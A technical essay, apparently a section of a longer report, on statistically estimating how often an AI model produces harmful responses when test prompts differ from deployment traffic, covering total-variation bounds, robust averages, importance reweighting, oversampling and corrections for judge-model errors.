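Total variation (TV) is a simpler starting point for yes/no data. Let p be the test rate, q the deployed rate and d the TV radius, so that q lies within d of p. Suppose d is at most one half and p is 50%. Then q could be 50% − d or 50% + d, and the test data would look the same either way. These two rates are 2d apart, so any estimate is off by at least d for one of them. No estimator can therefore have a worst-case error below d over all rates, even with unlimited data.

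The plain average comes close to this limit. Its expected distance from p is at most √(p(1 − p)/n), which never exceeds 1/(2√n), and p is at most d away from q. Its worst-case expected error is therefore at most

d + 1/(2√n)

With d = 0.05 and 1,000 independent prompts, the plain average guarantees an expected error of at most 6.6 percentage points, and no estimator can guarantee less than 5. Another estimator could therefore improve the guarantee by at most 1.6 points. With 100,000 prompts, the maximum improvement falls to 0.16 points.

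Chao and Dobriban generalize this two-point argument to any distance between distributions, but for absolute error their version gives a limit of only d/2. *Learning Discrete Distributions from Untrusted Batches* (Qiao and Valiant, 2017) proves the limit of d for a related problem, in which many sources supply data from distributions up to d away from the target. Even with only two possible outcomes and unlimited sources, no algorithm can get closer than d with probability above one half.

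The plain average is nearly minimax optimal here. For yes/no data without a shift, the exact minimax rule under squared error is a textbook result that adds √n/2 imaginary harmful responses and √n/2 imaginary harmless ones before taking the average. After a test of 1,000 responses with no harm, this rule would estimate a harm rate of 1.5%. Its worst case is slightly better because it does better at rates near 50%, which don't matter when evaluating a rare harm.

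### Why the range matters more near zero

Suppose the model gives 8 harmful responses in 1,000, a plain average of 0.8%. If we ignore sampling error, a TV radius of 0.05 means the deployed rate could be anywhere from 0 to 5.8%. The plain average could therefore be too high by at most 0.8 percentage points, but too low by as much as 5.

If the aim were to minimise the worst error for this result, the best estimate would be the middle of the range, 2.9%. The same rule would give 2.5% for a model with no harmful responses, so the estimate would depend far more on the assumed radius than on the test results.

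It is better to report the range itself. Horowitz and Manski (1992), in *Identification and Robustness in the Presence of Errors in Data*, derive this range for any probability when up to a known share of the data may be wrong. They point out that robust estimation also assumes a limit on that share, even if it is unstated. A breakdown point of 10% is useful only if there is reason to think that less than 10% of the data are bad.

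They also distinguish two questions. Robust statisticians fix the truth and ask, before any data are collected, how far bad data could move an estimate. Horowitz and Manski fix the data and ask which truths are compatible with them. The first approach favours the plain average when all possible rates are considered, and the second gives the lopsided range for the test that was run. The published version, *Identification and Robustness with Contaminated and Corrupted Data* (Horowitz and Manski, 1995), argues that estimating the bounds is "more natural" than giving a single number that the data can't determine.

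The range is much narrower if the bad data are a separate group mixed in with a faithful sample, as in Huber's model. Suppose 95% of the test prompts are a faithful sample of deployment and the other 5% are irrelevant. In the worst case, all 8 harmful responses came from the faithful part, so the deployed rate is 0.8%/0.95, or 0.84%. Horowitz and Manski call this contaminated sampling. Their "corrupted sampling" model drops the assumption that the errors are unrelated to the true outcomes, and it gives the upper limit of 5.8%.

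Whether the upper limit on the deployment rate should be 0.84% or 5.8% depends on what the test might be missing. The lower limit applies only if the test contains the deployment mix plus some unrelated prompts. If up to 5% of deployment prompts are of a kind the test left out, only the higher limit is safe. The test rate has a 95% upper limit of about 1.4%, and using that figure to allow for sampling error raises the two limits to about 1.5% and 6.4%.

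### What robust averages do to rare harms

The same test of 1,000 responses has 992 zeros and 8 ones. A trimmed mean that drops 1% from each end removes 10 zeros from the bottom and all 8 ones plus 2 zeros from the top, so it equals zero. The median is also zero, and would stay zero even if 499 responses were harmful.

The median of means does no better when there are many groups. With 25 groups of 40 responses, the 8 harmful ones fall into at most 8 groups, so at least 17 groups average zero and the median is zero. With fewer groups, the estimate moves in large steps. If there are five groups of 200, each group's average is a multiple of 0.5%, so the median is too, and it can't equal the observed 0.8%.

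Trimming also distorts comparisons between models. A model with 2 harmful responses and one with 10 would both get a rate of zero. A model with 18 would have 8 among the remaining 980 responses, a rate of 0.8%, which is less than half its observed rate.

These results don't contradict the theory of robust averages. Lugosi and Mendelson (2019), in *Mean estimation and regression under heavy-tailed distributions*, survey estimators that work for any distribution with a finite variance. They prove that, with about 8 log(1/δ) groups, the median of means is within

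σ √(32 log(1/δ)/n)

of the true mean, with probability at least 1 − δ. For a harm rate of 0.8%, 1,000 responses and 95% confidence, this margin is about 2.8 percentage points. An estimate of zero is well within it. The guarantee holds, but its margin is more than three times the rate that the evaluator wants to know.

Rare events are the hard case for every estimator. Lugosi and Mendelson's proof that no rule can do much better in general uses a variable that is nearly always zero and occasionally takes a large value. A sample may contain none of the large values, and it then holds no information about their size or direction.

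A robust average treats extreme values as likely errors. In a test for rare harm, the extreme values are the harmful results, scored as 1, and they are the only evidence of harm. The plain average doesn't need protection from extreme values, because changing one of n yes/no results moves it by at most 1/n. Ruckstuhl and Welsh (2001), in *Robust fitting of the binomial model*, analysed counts of successes in m trials and found that the standard estimate "cannot be improved on for m = 1 but can be for m > 1". Single yes/no results are the m = 1 case, where the standard estimate is the plain average.

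When m > 1, the evaluator samples several responses to each prompt. If most prompts produce 0 or 1 harmful responses in ten and one prompt produces ten, a robust fit would treat that prompt as an outlier and reduce its weight. Reducing the weight makes sense if the evaluator believes all prompts share the same chance of harm and suspects a recording error. In a safety test, though, the chance of harm varies widely between prompts, and the outlier may be the most important finding.

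### Where robust averages help

Robust averages are useful for graded severity scores when extreme scores are more likely to be mistakes than real. Suppose the severity of harmful responses clusters around 30 on a scale from 0 to 100, and a software fault records 5% of the scores as 100. The fault raises the mean to about 33.5 but hardly changes the median. Horowitz and Manski's bounds apply here too. If up to 5% of the scores could be wrong in any way, the true median lies between the 45th and 55th percentiles of the recorded scores, again ignoring sampling error.

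However, the median and the mean can differ greatly. If 95% of responses have a severity of 0 and the other 5% have a severity of 80, the mean is 4 and the median is 0, so an evaluator who wants the average harm per response can't replace the mean with the median. Robust averages also need an assumption about the shape of the distribution, for example that the clean scores are symmetric around their centre. Without one, the two-point argument for yes/no outcomes also applies to scores between 0 and 1, and no estimator of the mean can guarantee an error below d.

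#### Corrupted labels

Robust methods can also help with yes/no labels if the evaluator knows who supplied each one. Suppose 20 annotators each label 50 randomly assigned responses, the true harm rate is 0.8%, and one annotator marks everything as harmful. The measured rate is then nearly 6%, and the evaluator can't distinguish the wrong labels from real harms by looking at the pooled labels. Grouping the labels by annotator shows that one annotator has a rate of 100% while most of the others have 0 or 2%, so the evaluator can set that annotator's labels aside.

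Qiao and Valiant show that if a share η of sources is corrupt and each source supplies m labels, such grouping reduces the unavoidable error from about η to about η/√m, up to a constant factor. With 5% of annotators corrupt and 50 labels each, η/√m is 0.7 percentage points, compared with 5 for η. Kamath, Majid and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Optimal Learning of Discrete Distributions with Person-Level Privacy*, give an efficient algorithm that nearly reaches the η/√m limit. Both guarantees require a small share of corrupt sources, which must be below 1 in 900 in Qiao and Valiant's original theorem.

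Grouping doesn't remove a shift that affects every source. If all the annotators label responses to the same unrepresentative prompts, their labels agree but misrepresent deployment in the same way. In both papers' results, a shift in the honest sources adds an error about as large as the shift, however many labels each source provides.

Bad labels can do more damage when the evaluator fits a model to them. In *Robust Inference with Binary Data*, Victoria-Feser (2025) finds that the standard fit for logistic regression, which predicts a yes/no outcome from other variables, can mislead. For instance, if an evaluator models harm as a function of prompt length, one wrong label on an extremely long prompt can shift the whole fitted curve. A robust fit gives such a point less weight.

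#### Costs without an upper limit

The case for robust averages is strongest when the measured quantity has no upper limit, such as the financial loss from an agent's mistake. If the evaluator knows only that the variance is finite, the best general guarantee for the plain average is Chebyshev's inequality, which puts it within σ/√(nδ) of the true mean with probability at least 1 − δ. The margin for the median of means grows much more slowly as the required confidence rises.

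| Accepted chance of a larger error | Margin for the plain average | Margin for the median of means |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 σ/√n | 12 σ/√n |
| 0.1% | 32 σ/√n | 15 σ/√n |
| One in a million | 1,000 σ/√n | 21 σ/√n |

At 99% confidence, the plain average still has the slightly better guarantee, so the median of means is worth using only when the evaluator needs very high confidence. The number of groups also depends on the confidence level, so the same data give different estimates at different levels.

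Van Parys and Zwart (2025), in *Robust Mean Estimation for Optimization*, object that such guarantees treat overestimates and underestimates alike, whereas a decision-maker usually fears one more than the other. They also note that using the guarantees for truncation and the median of means requires numerical information about the distribution's variance or other moments. Their own estimator takes the worst-case mean over a KL ball around the data. It is the least cautious estimator that keeps the chance of overestimating a non-negative revenue below a chosen level, at least as the sample grows.

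A safety evaluator has the opposite worry, underestimating a cost. Van Parys and Zwart's result doesn't carry over, because a sample that misses a large value makes the estimate too low, which is safe for revenue but dangerous for cost. Suppose one response in 100,000 causes a loss of $10 million and the rest cost nothing. The average cost is $100 per response, but a test of 1,000 responses has a 99% chance of recording no loss. The plain average, the median and the median of means would then all be zero. An upper limit on the average cost requires an assumption about the losses that the test didn't find, such as a cap on their size.

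The table below gives a reasonable default for each combination of data and shift, assuming that the evaluator wants a mean or a rate and that test results are independent unless they come in groups.

| Data | Up to a share d of results could be arbitrary | Every value could move a little (Wasserstein-2) |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no outcomes | Plain average, with the range from p − d to p + d, cut off at 0 and 1 | Same as on the left, with d = ε², since a yes/no value can't move a little |
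| Yes/no labels grouped by annotator | Compare annotators and reduce the weight of outlying ones | Plain average; grouping can't remove a shift that all annotators share |
| Scores with a fixed range | Plain average with a range; trimmed mean or median if the clean scores are roughly symmetric and the extremes are probably errors | Plain average |
| Unbounded values, roughly symmetric | Median or trimmed mean | Plain average, which is minimax optimal for location families |
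| Unbounded costs with rare large losses | No reliable estimate without a limit on the size of the losses | Plain average for squared error; median of means for very high confidence, if the variance has a known limit |

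## Can reweighting test prompts to match traffic repair the estimate?

An evaluator who knows how the mix of prompts has changed can correct the estimate by reweighting, instead of relying on a worst-case bound. Reweighting counts test prompts more if they are more common in deployment than in the test, and less if they are rarer. In the running example, this lowers the estimated harm rate from 1.005% to about 0.02%, the true rate. Reweighting fails if the test lacks some kinds of deployment prompts, if the weights are wrong or if the model's behaviour changes.

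### Importance weights and category averages

The rate under Q is the sum of Q(x) h(x) over all prompts. If every prompt that can occur in deployment can also occur in the test, we can multiply and divide each term by P(x):

Σ Q(x) h(x) = Σ P(x) [Q(x)/P(x)] h(x)

The right-hand side is an average under P, so test data can estimate it. The ratio w(x) = Q(x)/P(x) is the importance weight of prompt x. If yᵢ is 1 when prompt i led to the outcome and 0 otherwise, the estimate is

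(1/n) Σ w(xᵢ) yᵢ

This estimate is the plain average when all weights equal 1. It is unbiased under any covariate shift that satisfies the condition above, provided the weights are correct.

Evaluators can't compute Q(x)/P(x) for single prompts because nearly every long prompt is unique, but they can sort prompts into categories, measure the rate in each category and average the rates, weighting each by its category's share of traffic. This method, called post-stratification, gives the right result if the average rate within each category is the same in the test and in deployment.

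In the running example, harmful-intent prompts make up 50% of the test and 0.5% of deployment, so their weight is 0.005/0.5 = 0.01. Ordinary prompts have a weight of 0.995/0.5 = 1.99. The weighted harm rate is

0.5 × 0.01 × 2% + 0.5 × 1.99 × 0.01% ≈ 0.02%

The same weights lower the estimated refusal rate from 50.5% to 3.5%. They also give an estimated harm rate of 0.055% for the rival model, which corrects the test's ranking of the two models.

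*Persona-Augmented Benchmarking* (2025) applies post-stratification to a language-model benchmark whose questions a model rewrote in different styles. Some rewrites fail, which can leave too many easy questions, so the method groups questions by difficulty and weights the groups to match the original mix.

The evaluator also has to decide which population to match. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), which reweights a sample of web pages, notes that this choice determines which question the estimate answers. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026), which surveyed people who use AI assistants, found that several reasonable ways of weighting to AI users gave similar results, but weighting to the general population lowered ChatGPT's share as people's main assistant from 58% to 52%. A developer may have to choose between matching traffic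 on its consumer site and matching traffic through its API. If 0.5% of prompts on the site and 3% of prompts sent through the API have harmful intent, the model in the running example has a harm rate of 0.02% on the site and 0.07% through the API.

### What the weights cost

Unequal weights make an estimate noisier, because a few heavily weighted prompts count for more than the rest. The usual measure of this loss is the effective sample size, which is n divided by the mean squared weight. In the running example, the mean squared weight is

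0.5 × 0.01² + 0.5 × 1.99² ≈ 1.98

so 1,000 test prompts count as about 505. The weights almost ignore the half of the test with harmful intent. When the weights in a sample don't average exactly 1, evaluators use the more general formula (Σw)²/Σw².

This measure does not depend on the outcomes, so it is only a rough guide. For refusals, the weighted test is about as precise as 580 prompts drawn from deployment, fairly close to 505. For harm, it is as precise as 1,000 such prompts, because the test contains many more of the harmful-intent prompts that cause half of the harm in deployment.

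Even so, the harm estimate is poor. Most tests of this size find no harm on the ordinary prompts, and the weighted estimate is then around 0.01%, half the true rate. If one ordinary prompt does produce harm, the estimate jumps to about 0.21%, ten times the true rate. These errors average out over many tests, but a developer usually has only one. The upper limit on the deployed rate also stays at about 0.6% when the ordinary prompts produce no harm. Reweighting removes the bias from the prompt mix, but it doesn't add data on ordinary prompts.

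### Self-normalised and clipped weights

Very large weights make the estimate noisier. Suppose computer security questions make up 0.1% of a test but 10% of traffic, so each has a weight of 100. If the model's harm rate is 5% on these questions and 0.01% on everything else, the deployed rate is 0.51%. A test of 1,000 prompts contains about one security question on average, and has a 37% chance of containing none. If it contains one, the effective sample size is about 92, and a harmful answer to that question adds ten percentage points to the estimate.

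A self-normalised estimate divides by the total weight instead of by n:

Σ w(xᵢ) yᵢ / Σ w(xᵢ)

If the test happens to contain two security questions, the weights add up to about 1,100 instead of 1,000, and dividing by 1,100 partly compensates for the extra question. Self-normalising also keeps the estimate between 0 and 100%, and it works when the evaluator knows the weights only up to a constant factor. It adds a small bias, which shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n.

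Clipping replaces every weight above a chosen cap with the cap. With a cap of 10, the effective sample size in this example rises from about 92 to 910, but the estimate averages 0.06% instead of 0.51%. Self-normalising the clipped weights raises the average only to 0.065%. Clipping reduces some weights and increases none, so before normalisation it can only lower the expected estimate of the harm rate, which risks making the model look safer than it is.

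An evaluator can bound the error from clipping by adding up the weight it removed. Each security question loses 90 of its 100 units of weight, and these questions are 0.1% of the test, so the clipped estimate leaves out 9% of traffic. Without further assumptions, the true rate could be up to nine percentage points above the clipped one. Reporting the estimate at several caps also helps. If the estimate keeps rising as the cap is raised, clipping is probably causing it to miss harm.

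### Combining weights with a model of harm

Another approach is to predict the outcome. The evaluator fits a model ĥ(x) of the chance of harm to the test results, applies it to a sample of deployment prompts and averages the predictions. This needs no weights, but any error in ĥ carries over into the estimate. A doubly robust estimator adds a correction based on the weighted errors that ĥ makes on the test, using estimated weights ŵ:

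average of ĥ(x) over deployment prompts + average of ŵ(x) [y − ĥ(x)] over test prompts

If we treat ŵ and ĥ as fixed and subtract the true rate from the expected value of this estimate, the remaining bias is

Σ P(x) [ŵ(x) − w(x)] [h(x) − ĥ(x)]

Each term multiplies an error in the weights by an error in the model, so the bias is zero if either the weights or the model is exactly right. If the weights are correct, the second average removes any error in ĥ. If the model is correct, y − ĥ(x) averages zero for every prompt, so wrong weights add noise but no bias.

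Suppose the estimated weights in the running example imply that 0.6% of traffic has harmful intent instead of 0.5%, and the model predicts a harm rate of 3% on those prompts instead of 2%. Weighting alone then overestimates the deployed rate by 0.002 percentage points, and the model alone overestimates it by 0.005 points. The doubly robust estimate is 0.001 points too low. When both errors are larger, the doubly robust estimate can be worse than either method alone.

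*Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2025) tested such estimators on ratings of AI conversations. The researchers made both the conversations and the raters differ between the labelled data and the target, and let some raters drop out. To model the ratings, they used predictions from a language model asked to rate like a person with given characteristics. They checked how often a 95% confidence interval contained the true mean, and averaged the results over many settings.

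| Method | Helpfulness, 1–100: average error | Intervals containing the truth | Harmfulness, 1–4: average error | Intervals containing the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 1.30 | 0% | 0.10 | 0% |
| Weights only | 25.49 | 0% | 0.17 | 7% |
| Model only | 0.83 | 2% | 0.05 | 4% |
| Doubly robust, standard weights | 0.68 | 82% | 0.05 | 32% |
| Doubly robust, directly learned weights | 0.46 | 93% | 0.02 | 86% |

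Weighting alone did worse than no correction. The best method estimated the whole weight in one step, whereas the standard version estimated the shift and the dropout separately and then divided one by the other, which magnifies errors. Even the best method's intervals contained the true value less often than their stated confidence level. The data were partly artificial. A language model rather than people produced the helpfulness ratings, and in the main tests the researchers simulated the predictions by adding errors to these ratings.

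The weights and the outcome model in a doubly robust estimator often use the same categories or embeddings. If these leave out an important difference between prompts, both can be wrong at once, and then neither can correct for the other's error.

### A shift inside a category

Suppose the harmful-intent prompts in the running example are either direct or disguised, and the model does harm on 1% of the direct ones and 11% of the disguised ones. In the test, 90% of harmful-intent prompts are direct, which gives the same 2% harm rate as before. In deployment, half are disguised, so the rate is 6%.

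An evaluator who knows only the share of harmful-intent prompts still gets an estimate of 0.02%, but the deployed rate is

0.5% × 6% + 99.5% × 0.01% ≈ 0.04%

The estimate is half the true rate, but the calculation shows no sign of the error. The category shares and the weights for those categories are correct, and the effective sample size is still 505.

Splitting harmful-intent prompts into direct and disguised ones would solve the problem, but the evaluator has to think of the distinction and measure how common each kind is in traffic. Finer categories also contain fewer test prompts. This test has only about 50 disguised requests, which would produce five or six harmful responses. If there were dozens of such categories, many would contain almost no prompts.

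### Prompts without a counterpart, and changed behaviour

If 1% of deployment prompts are in a language missing from the test, reweighting the test prompts cannot represent them. A model ĥ can predict their outcomes, but only by extrapolating. The evaluator can instead reweight the test prompts to match the other 99% of traffic and allow the harm rate on the remaining 1% to be anywhere from 0% to 100%. In the running example, the deployed harm rate would then lie between about 0.02% and 1.02%. Most of that range comes from the untested 1%, so the evaluator should label prompts in that language next.

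Finding such prompts is difficult when nobody knows what is new about them. In *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026) train detectors only on safe inputs, then use them to flag inputs that produce unusual activity inside the model. Across six models, one of their detectors rated a random unsafe input as more unusual than a random safe one 76% to 94% of the time. A classifier trained on labelled unsafe examples ranked such pairs correctly 97% to 99% of the time. A similar detector trained on test prompts could flag traffic unlike anything in the test, but it would probably miss some.

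Weights also can't correct for a change in how the model responds to the same prompt, such as the elevenfold drop in harmful responses when Anthropic added a system prompt to Claude Fable 5.1. Reweighting results from the run without the system prompt would still have estimated the model's behaviour without it. Fixing this requires rerunning the test under deployment conditions and then applying the weights.

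### When the weights are estimated

If prompts are grouped into categories, an evaluator can estimate the weights by counting the test and deployment prompts in each category. For free text, the usual method is to train a classifier to tell test prompts from deployment prompts. If the classifier was trained on equal numbers of each and gives prompt x a probability c(x) of coming from deployment, the estimated weight is c(x)/(1 − c(x)).

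In *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) used this method to adapt judge models' confidence scores to new kinds of task, such as from maths problems to summaries. They first tested it on an artificial shift designed so that weighting had to help. Weighting reduced the error (the mean squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome) from 0.324 to 0.256, about as much as the true weights did. On real changes of task, the error was 0.362 with or without weighting.

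In the typical case, the classifier separated the old and new tasks perfectly, which suggests that they did not overlap. After clipping and normalisation, the weights were nearly equal, and the effective sample size was 23.9 out of 24. Nearly equal weights are reassuring if the two sets of prompts are alike, but they can also arise when the sets are so different that no test prompt resembles the new ones more than another. The classifier's accuracy distinguishes the two cases. The experiment used only 24 prompts per task for fitting and a classifier based on word counts, so it doesn't show that better representations of the text would fail too.

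Aldirawi, Li and Guo (2026) show in *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* that, for a yes/no outcome, wrong weights bias the estimate by at most the average size of the error in the weights, Σ P(x) |ŵ(x) − w(x)|. If the evaluator in the running example believed that 1% of traffic had harmful intent when the true share was 0.5%, both weights would be off by 0.01. The limit on the bias would then be one percentage point, although the actual bias would be only 0.01 points. Like the total variation bound, this limit doesn't take into account that harm is rare.

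Their main subject is conformal risk control, which uses labelled data to choose a setting, such as the threshold of a safety filter, that keeps the expected loss below a target. They extend it to a shifted deployment by weighting the losses, assuming that the evaluator knows the weights and that none exceeds a bound W. They also assume that at least one setting is safe enough to fall back on. For m candidate settings and losses between 0 and 1, the expected loss can exceed the target by at most

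W [√(log(2m)/(2n)) + 1/(2√(2n log(2m)))]

plus a term that shrinks exponentially as n grows.

With 100 settings, 1,000 labelled prompts and the running example's largest weight of 1.99, the main term is about 11 percentage points. Reducing it to 0.1 points would take about 12.5 million prompts. The excess is proportional to the largest weight, W, so doubling W requires four times as many prompts for the same guarantee. With the weight of 100 from the security example, 1,000 prompts guarantee nothing. Clipping would lower W, but the guarantee would then apply to a biased estimate of the risk.

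### Reweighting old responses

Developers can also try to reuse labelled responses from an old model to evaluate a new one. They keep the same prompts and weight each response by its probability under the new model divided by its probability under the old one. But a response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so small differences compound. If the new model makes each of 200 tokens 5% more likely, the weight is 1.05²⁰⁰, or about 17,000.

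Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, tested reweighting on 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. They used responses from Llama 3.3 70B to estimate the quality of four other set-ups: an identical copy, a larger model, the same model with a different system prompt, and one that gave deliberately unhelpful answers. They treated GPT-5's scores as the truth and based their estimates on scores from a much cheaper model, calibrated on a sample of GPT-5's.

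For the three set-ups that differed from the original, the raw weights had an effective sample size below 1% of n. Landesberg and Narayan smoothed the weights, which raised it to between 82% and 95% of n. The weighted estimates still put pairs of set-ups in the right order only 47% of the time, no better than chance, although they had expected smoothing to solve the problem. Generating new responses and scoring them with the calibrated judge gave the right order 94.4% of the time. A doubly robust combination of old and new responses did so 94.1% of the time, so including the old responses didn't help.

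Landesberg and Narayan attribute the failure partly to coverage. Only 19% to 49% of the old responses fell inside a region containing 90% of the new model's most typical responses, and they recommend at least 70% before relying on old responses. However, in their formula for the smallest possible standard error, 19% coverage only about doubles the error. The total inflation for these set-ups was 24- to 61-fold, so most of it must come from differences within the region. The token probabilities were also unreliable, since even for the identical copy the raw effective sample size was 26% of n instead of 100%. They could not separate the two causes.

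The experiment shows that smoothing the weights on responses can produce an excellent effective sample size without improving the estimate. Because it weighted responses and measured general quality, it doesn't show that weighting prompts by category fails for harm or refusals. For a new model, it is safer to generate new responses and weight only the prompts.

*OTROPE* (Xiang, Zhang and Cai, 2026) avoids probability ratios by choosing weights that bring the labelled cases as close as possible to the unlabelled ones, measured by Wasserstein distance between embeddings. In effect, each labelled case is weighted by the share of unlabelled cases nearest to it. The method combines these weights with a model's predictions, as in a doubly robust estimator, and the paper reports smaller errors than with ratio-based weights. An evaluator could apply the method to prompts and get an estimate even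 when no test prompt exactly matches a deployment prompt. But it assumes that prompts with similar embeddings lead to similar outcomes, and small changes of wording can turn a refusal into an answer.

### Oversampling rare harm

Weights are most reliable when the evaluator chose the sampling probabilities and so knows them exactly. The evaluator can then look for harm where it is most likely and reweight the results to match normal traffic.

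Suppose the harm rate in traffic is 0.1%, and an automatic risk score flags 1% of prompts, which account for 90% of the harm. The harm rate is then 9% on flagged prompts and about 0.01% on the rest. If an evaluator labeled 10,000 randomly chosen prompts, they would find about 10 harmful cases, and the estimate would have a standard error of 0.032 percentage points. If they instead labeled 5,000 prompts from each group, they would find about 450 harmful cases. Weighting each group's harm rate by its share of traffic would then give an estimate with a standard error of 0.015 points. Random sampling would take about 47,000 labels to reach the same precision.

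Finding 45 times as many harmful cases only halves the standard error because almost all the remaining uncertainty comes from the unflagged prompts. A sample of 5,000 unflagged prompts contains a harmful case less than half the time, and each one found adds 0.02 percentage points to the estimate, a hundred times as much as a flagged case. An evaluator who labelled only the flagged prompts could not tell how much harm the risk score misses.

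*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system at Pinterest, where it has run daily for over a year. It estimates the share of views that go to content breaking a given policy. The system samples each item with a probability roughly proportional to its views times its risk score, uses a language model to label the sampled items, and divides each result by that probability. If the risk score gets worse, the estimate becomes noisier but not biased, because the score affects only which items are sampled. A small constant added to every score gives each item some chance of selection. Dobi and colleagues recommend favouring risky items only as strongly as needed to find enough violations, because beyond a certain point the weights become too uneven and precision falls sharply.

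*Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Brawand, Peterson and colleagues, 2026) directs expert labels to the cases where cheaper automatic predictions are most likely to be wrong, but requires every case to have some chance of selection. A selected case that had a 1% chance counts 100 times, so evaluators should avoid very small probabilities.

Evaluators have to record these probabilities. *From a Word-Level Dictionary to Sentence-Level Semantics* (2026) warns that without them, pooled results from an arbitrary mixture of likely and unlikely cases estimate "no well-defined quantity". Many safety benchmarks have this problem because their builders collected difficult prompts without recording how common they were. Evaluators need category shares from real traffic before they can use these benchmarks' results to estimate a deployed rate.

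Reweighting can also estimate how often a model gives a rare response to a single prompt. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) samples from a deliberately less safe version of the model and weights each response by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. If a harmful response has a one-in-a-million chance under the original and a one-in-a-thousand chance under the unsafe version, it gets a weight of 0.001. This requires far fewer samples than drawing from the original model, provided that the unsafe version produces the same kinds of harm. If it never produces some of them, the estimate will be too low.

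## Which correction for judge errors survives a change in the harm rate?

Reweighting changes how much each test result counts but does not correct errors in those results. When harm is rare, a judge model's mistakes can outnumber the real harms. Evaluators can correct for these mistakes by having people label some of the responses, but the usual corrections make different assumptions about what stays the same between the labelled responses and deployment.

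### False alarms and missed harms

A judge's sensitivity is the share of harmful responses that it flags. Its specificity is the share of harmless responses that it leaves unflagged. Both treat human labels as the truth. The share of all responses that the judge flags is then

flagged rate = sensitivity × harm rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − harm rate)

Suppose a judge with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99.5% labels the deployment responses in the running example, where the true harm rate is 0.02%. Of a million responses, about 200 are harmful, and the judge flags 180 of them. It also flags 0.5% of the 999,800 harmless ones, or about 5,000. In total it flags about 0.52% of responses, which is 26 times the true harm rate, and fewer than 4% of the flagged responses are harmful.

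The same judge looks much better in the test, where the true rate is 1.005%, the judge flags 1.40%, and about 65% of its flags are correct.

Judges can be far less accurate than this on difficult material. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) used a group of judge models that labeled 16.4% of hazardous responses as safe and 37.9% of safe responses as unsafe. With those error rates, a model whose responses were all safe would get a measured unsafe rate of about 38%. The benchmark grades each system relative to a fixed reference, which cancels some of the error, and its documentation warns against treating the absolute rates as precise.

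### Two corrections

Both corrections need a calibration set, which is a set of responses that people and the judge have both labelled. The Rogan–Gladen correction dates from 1978 and comes from epidemiology, where it estimates how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. It solves the formula above for the harm rate:

harm rate ≈ (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

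*Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) introduced a more general method. For a rate, it measures how far the judge's average lies above the human average in the calibration set, and subtracts that difference:

harm rate ≈ flagged rate in deployment − (flagged rate − human-labelled rate in the calibration set)

Suppose the evaluator has so many human labels from the running example's test that sampling error is negligible, but none from deployment. In the test, the judge's average error is 1.40% − 1.005%, or about 0.39 percentage points. Subtracting this from 0.52% gives a deployed harm rate of about 0.12%, six times the true rate. The Rogan–Gladen correction gives

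(0.518% − 0.5%) / 0.895 ≈ 0.02%

The difference arises because the average error depends on how common harm is. False alarms raise the flagged rate and missed harms lower it. In the test, false alarms add 0.495 points and missed harms take away 0.1 points. In deployment, false alarms add 0.5 points, but there is so little harm to miss that almost nothing offsets them. The error measured in the test is therefore too small, and about 0.1 points of false alarms remain in the estimate. In general, the bias is

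(2 − sensitivity − specificity) × (harm rate in the calibration set − harm rate in deployment)

A judge's sensitivity and specificity can stay the same when the harm rate changes, because sensitivity is measured only on harmful responses and specificity only on harmless ones. For example, a judge can wrongly flag one in 200 harmless responses whether those make up 99% or 99.98% of the total.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows how closely the two corrections are related. Both have the form

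human-labelled rate in the calibration set + λ × (flagged rate in deployment − flagged rate in the calibration set)

and differ only in λ. When the true harm rate falls by one point, this judge's flagged rate falls by only 0.895 points, which is sensitivity + specificity − 1, a quantity known as Youden's J. To recover the full change, the evaluator has to divide by J, and setting λ to 1/J gives exactly the Rogan–Gladen estimate. The other choices of λ leave the estimate too close to the test rate:

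| Method | λ | Estimate (true rate 0.02%) |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels from the test alone | 0 | 1.005% |
| PPI++, a version that chooses λ to minimise sampling noise | 0.65 | 0.44% |
| Basic prediction-powered inference | 1 | 0.12% |
| Rogan–Gladen | 1.12 | 0.02% |

PPI++ does worse than the basic version here because it chooses λ by assuming that the calibration set and deployment have the same distribution. *Prediction-Powered Inference* describes another version for cases where the mix of true labels changes. Like Rogan–Gladen, that version uses the error rates within each class, so the bias affects only the standard forms of the method.

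### A simulation with a shifted calibration set

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, tested five estimators on simulated data. Their outcome was whether an answer is correct, but the mathematics is the same for harm. The judge had a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70%, and the true rate in the test set was always 50%. The rate in the calibration set varied from 25% to 75%. Each run used 1,000 test cases and 200 calibration cases, and the researchers averaged the results over 10,000 runs. They plotted the biases. At the two ends of the range, their formulas give these values, in percentage points:

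| Estimator | Calibration rate 25% | Calibration rate 75% |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged rate, uncorrected | +10 | +10 |
| Human labels from the calibration set alone | −25 | +25 |
| Prediction-powered inference | −10 | +10 |
| Conditional calibration | −18 | +16 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 0 | 0 |

Conditional calibration applies the shares of flagged and unflagged cases that were truly positive in the calibration set to new data. These shares depend heavily on the underlying harm rate. In the running example, 65% of the judge's flags are correct in the test but only 3.5% in deployment, so this method would estimate a deployed harm rate of 0.44%. A simpler correction multiplies the flagged rate by the share of flags that are correct, as *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) does for attack success rates. It has the same weakness if the evaluator measures that share in one setting and uses it in another.

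The simulated judge had the same error rates in both sets by design, so the zero bias for Rogan–Gladen confirms the algebra but can't show whether real judges' error rates are also the same in both sets.

### When the distributions match

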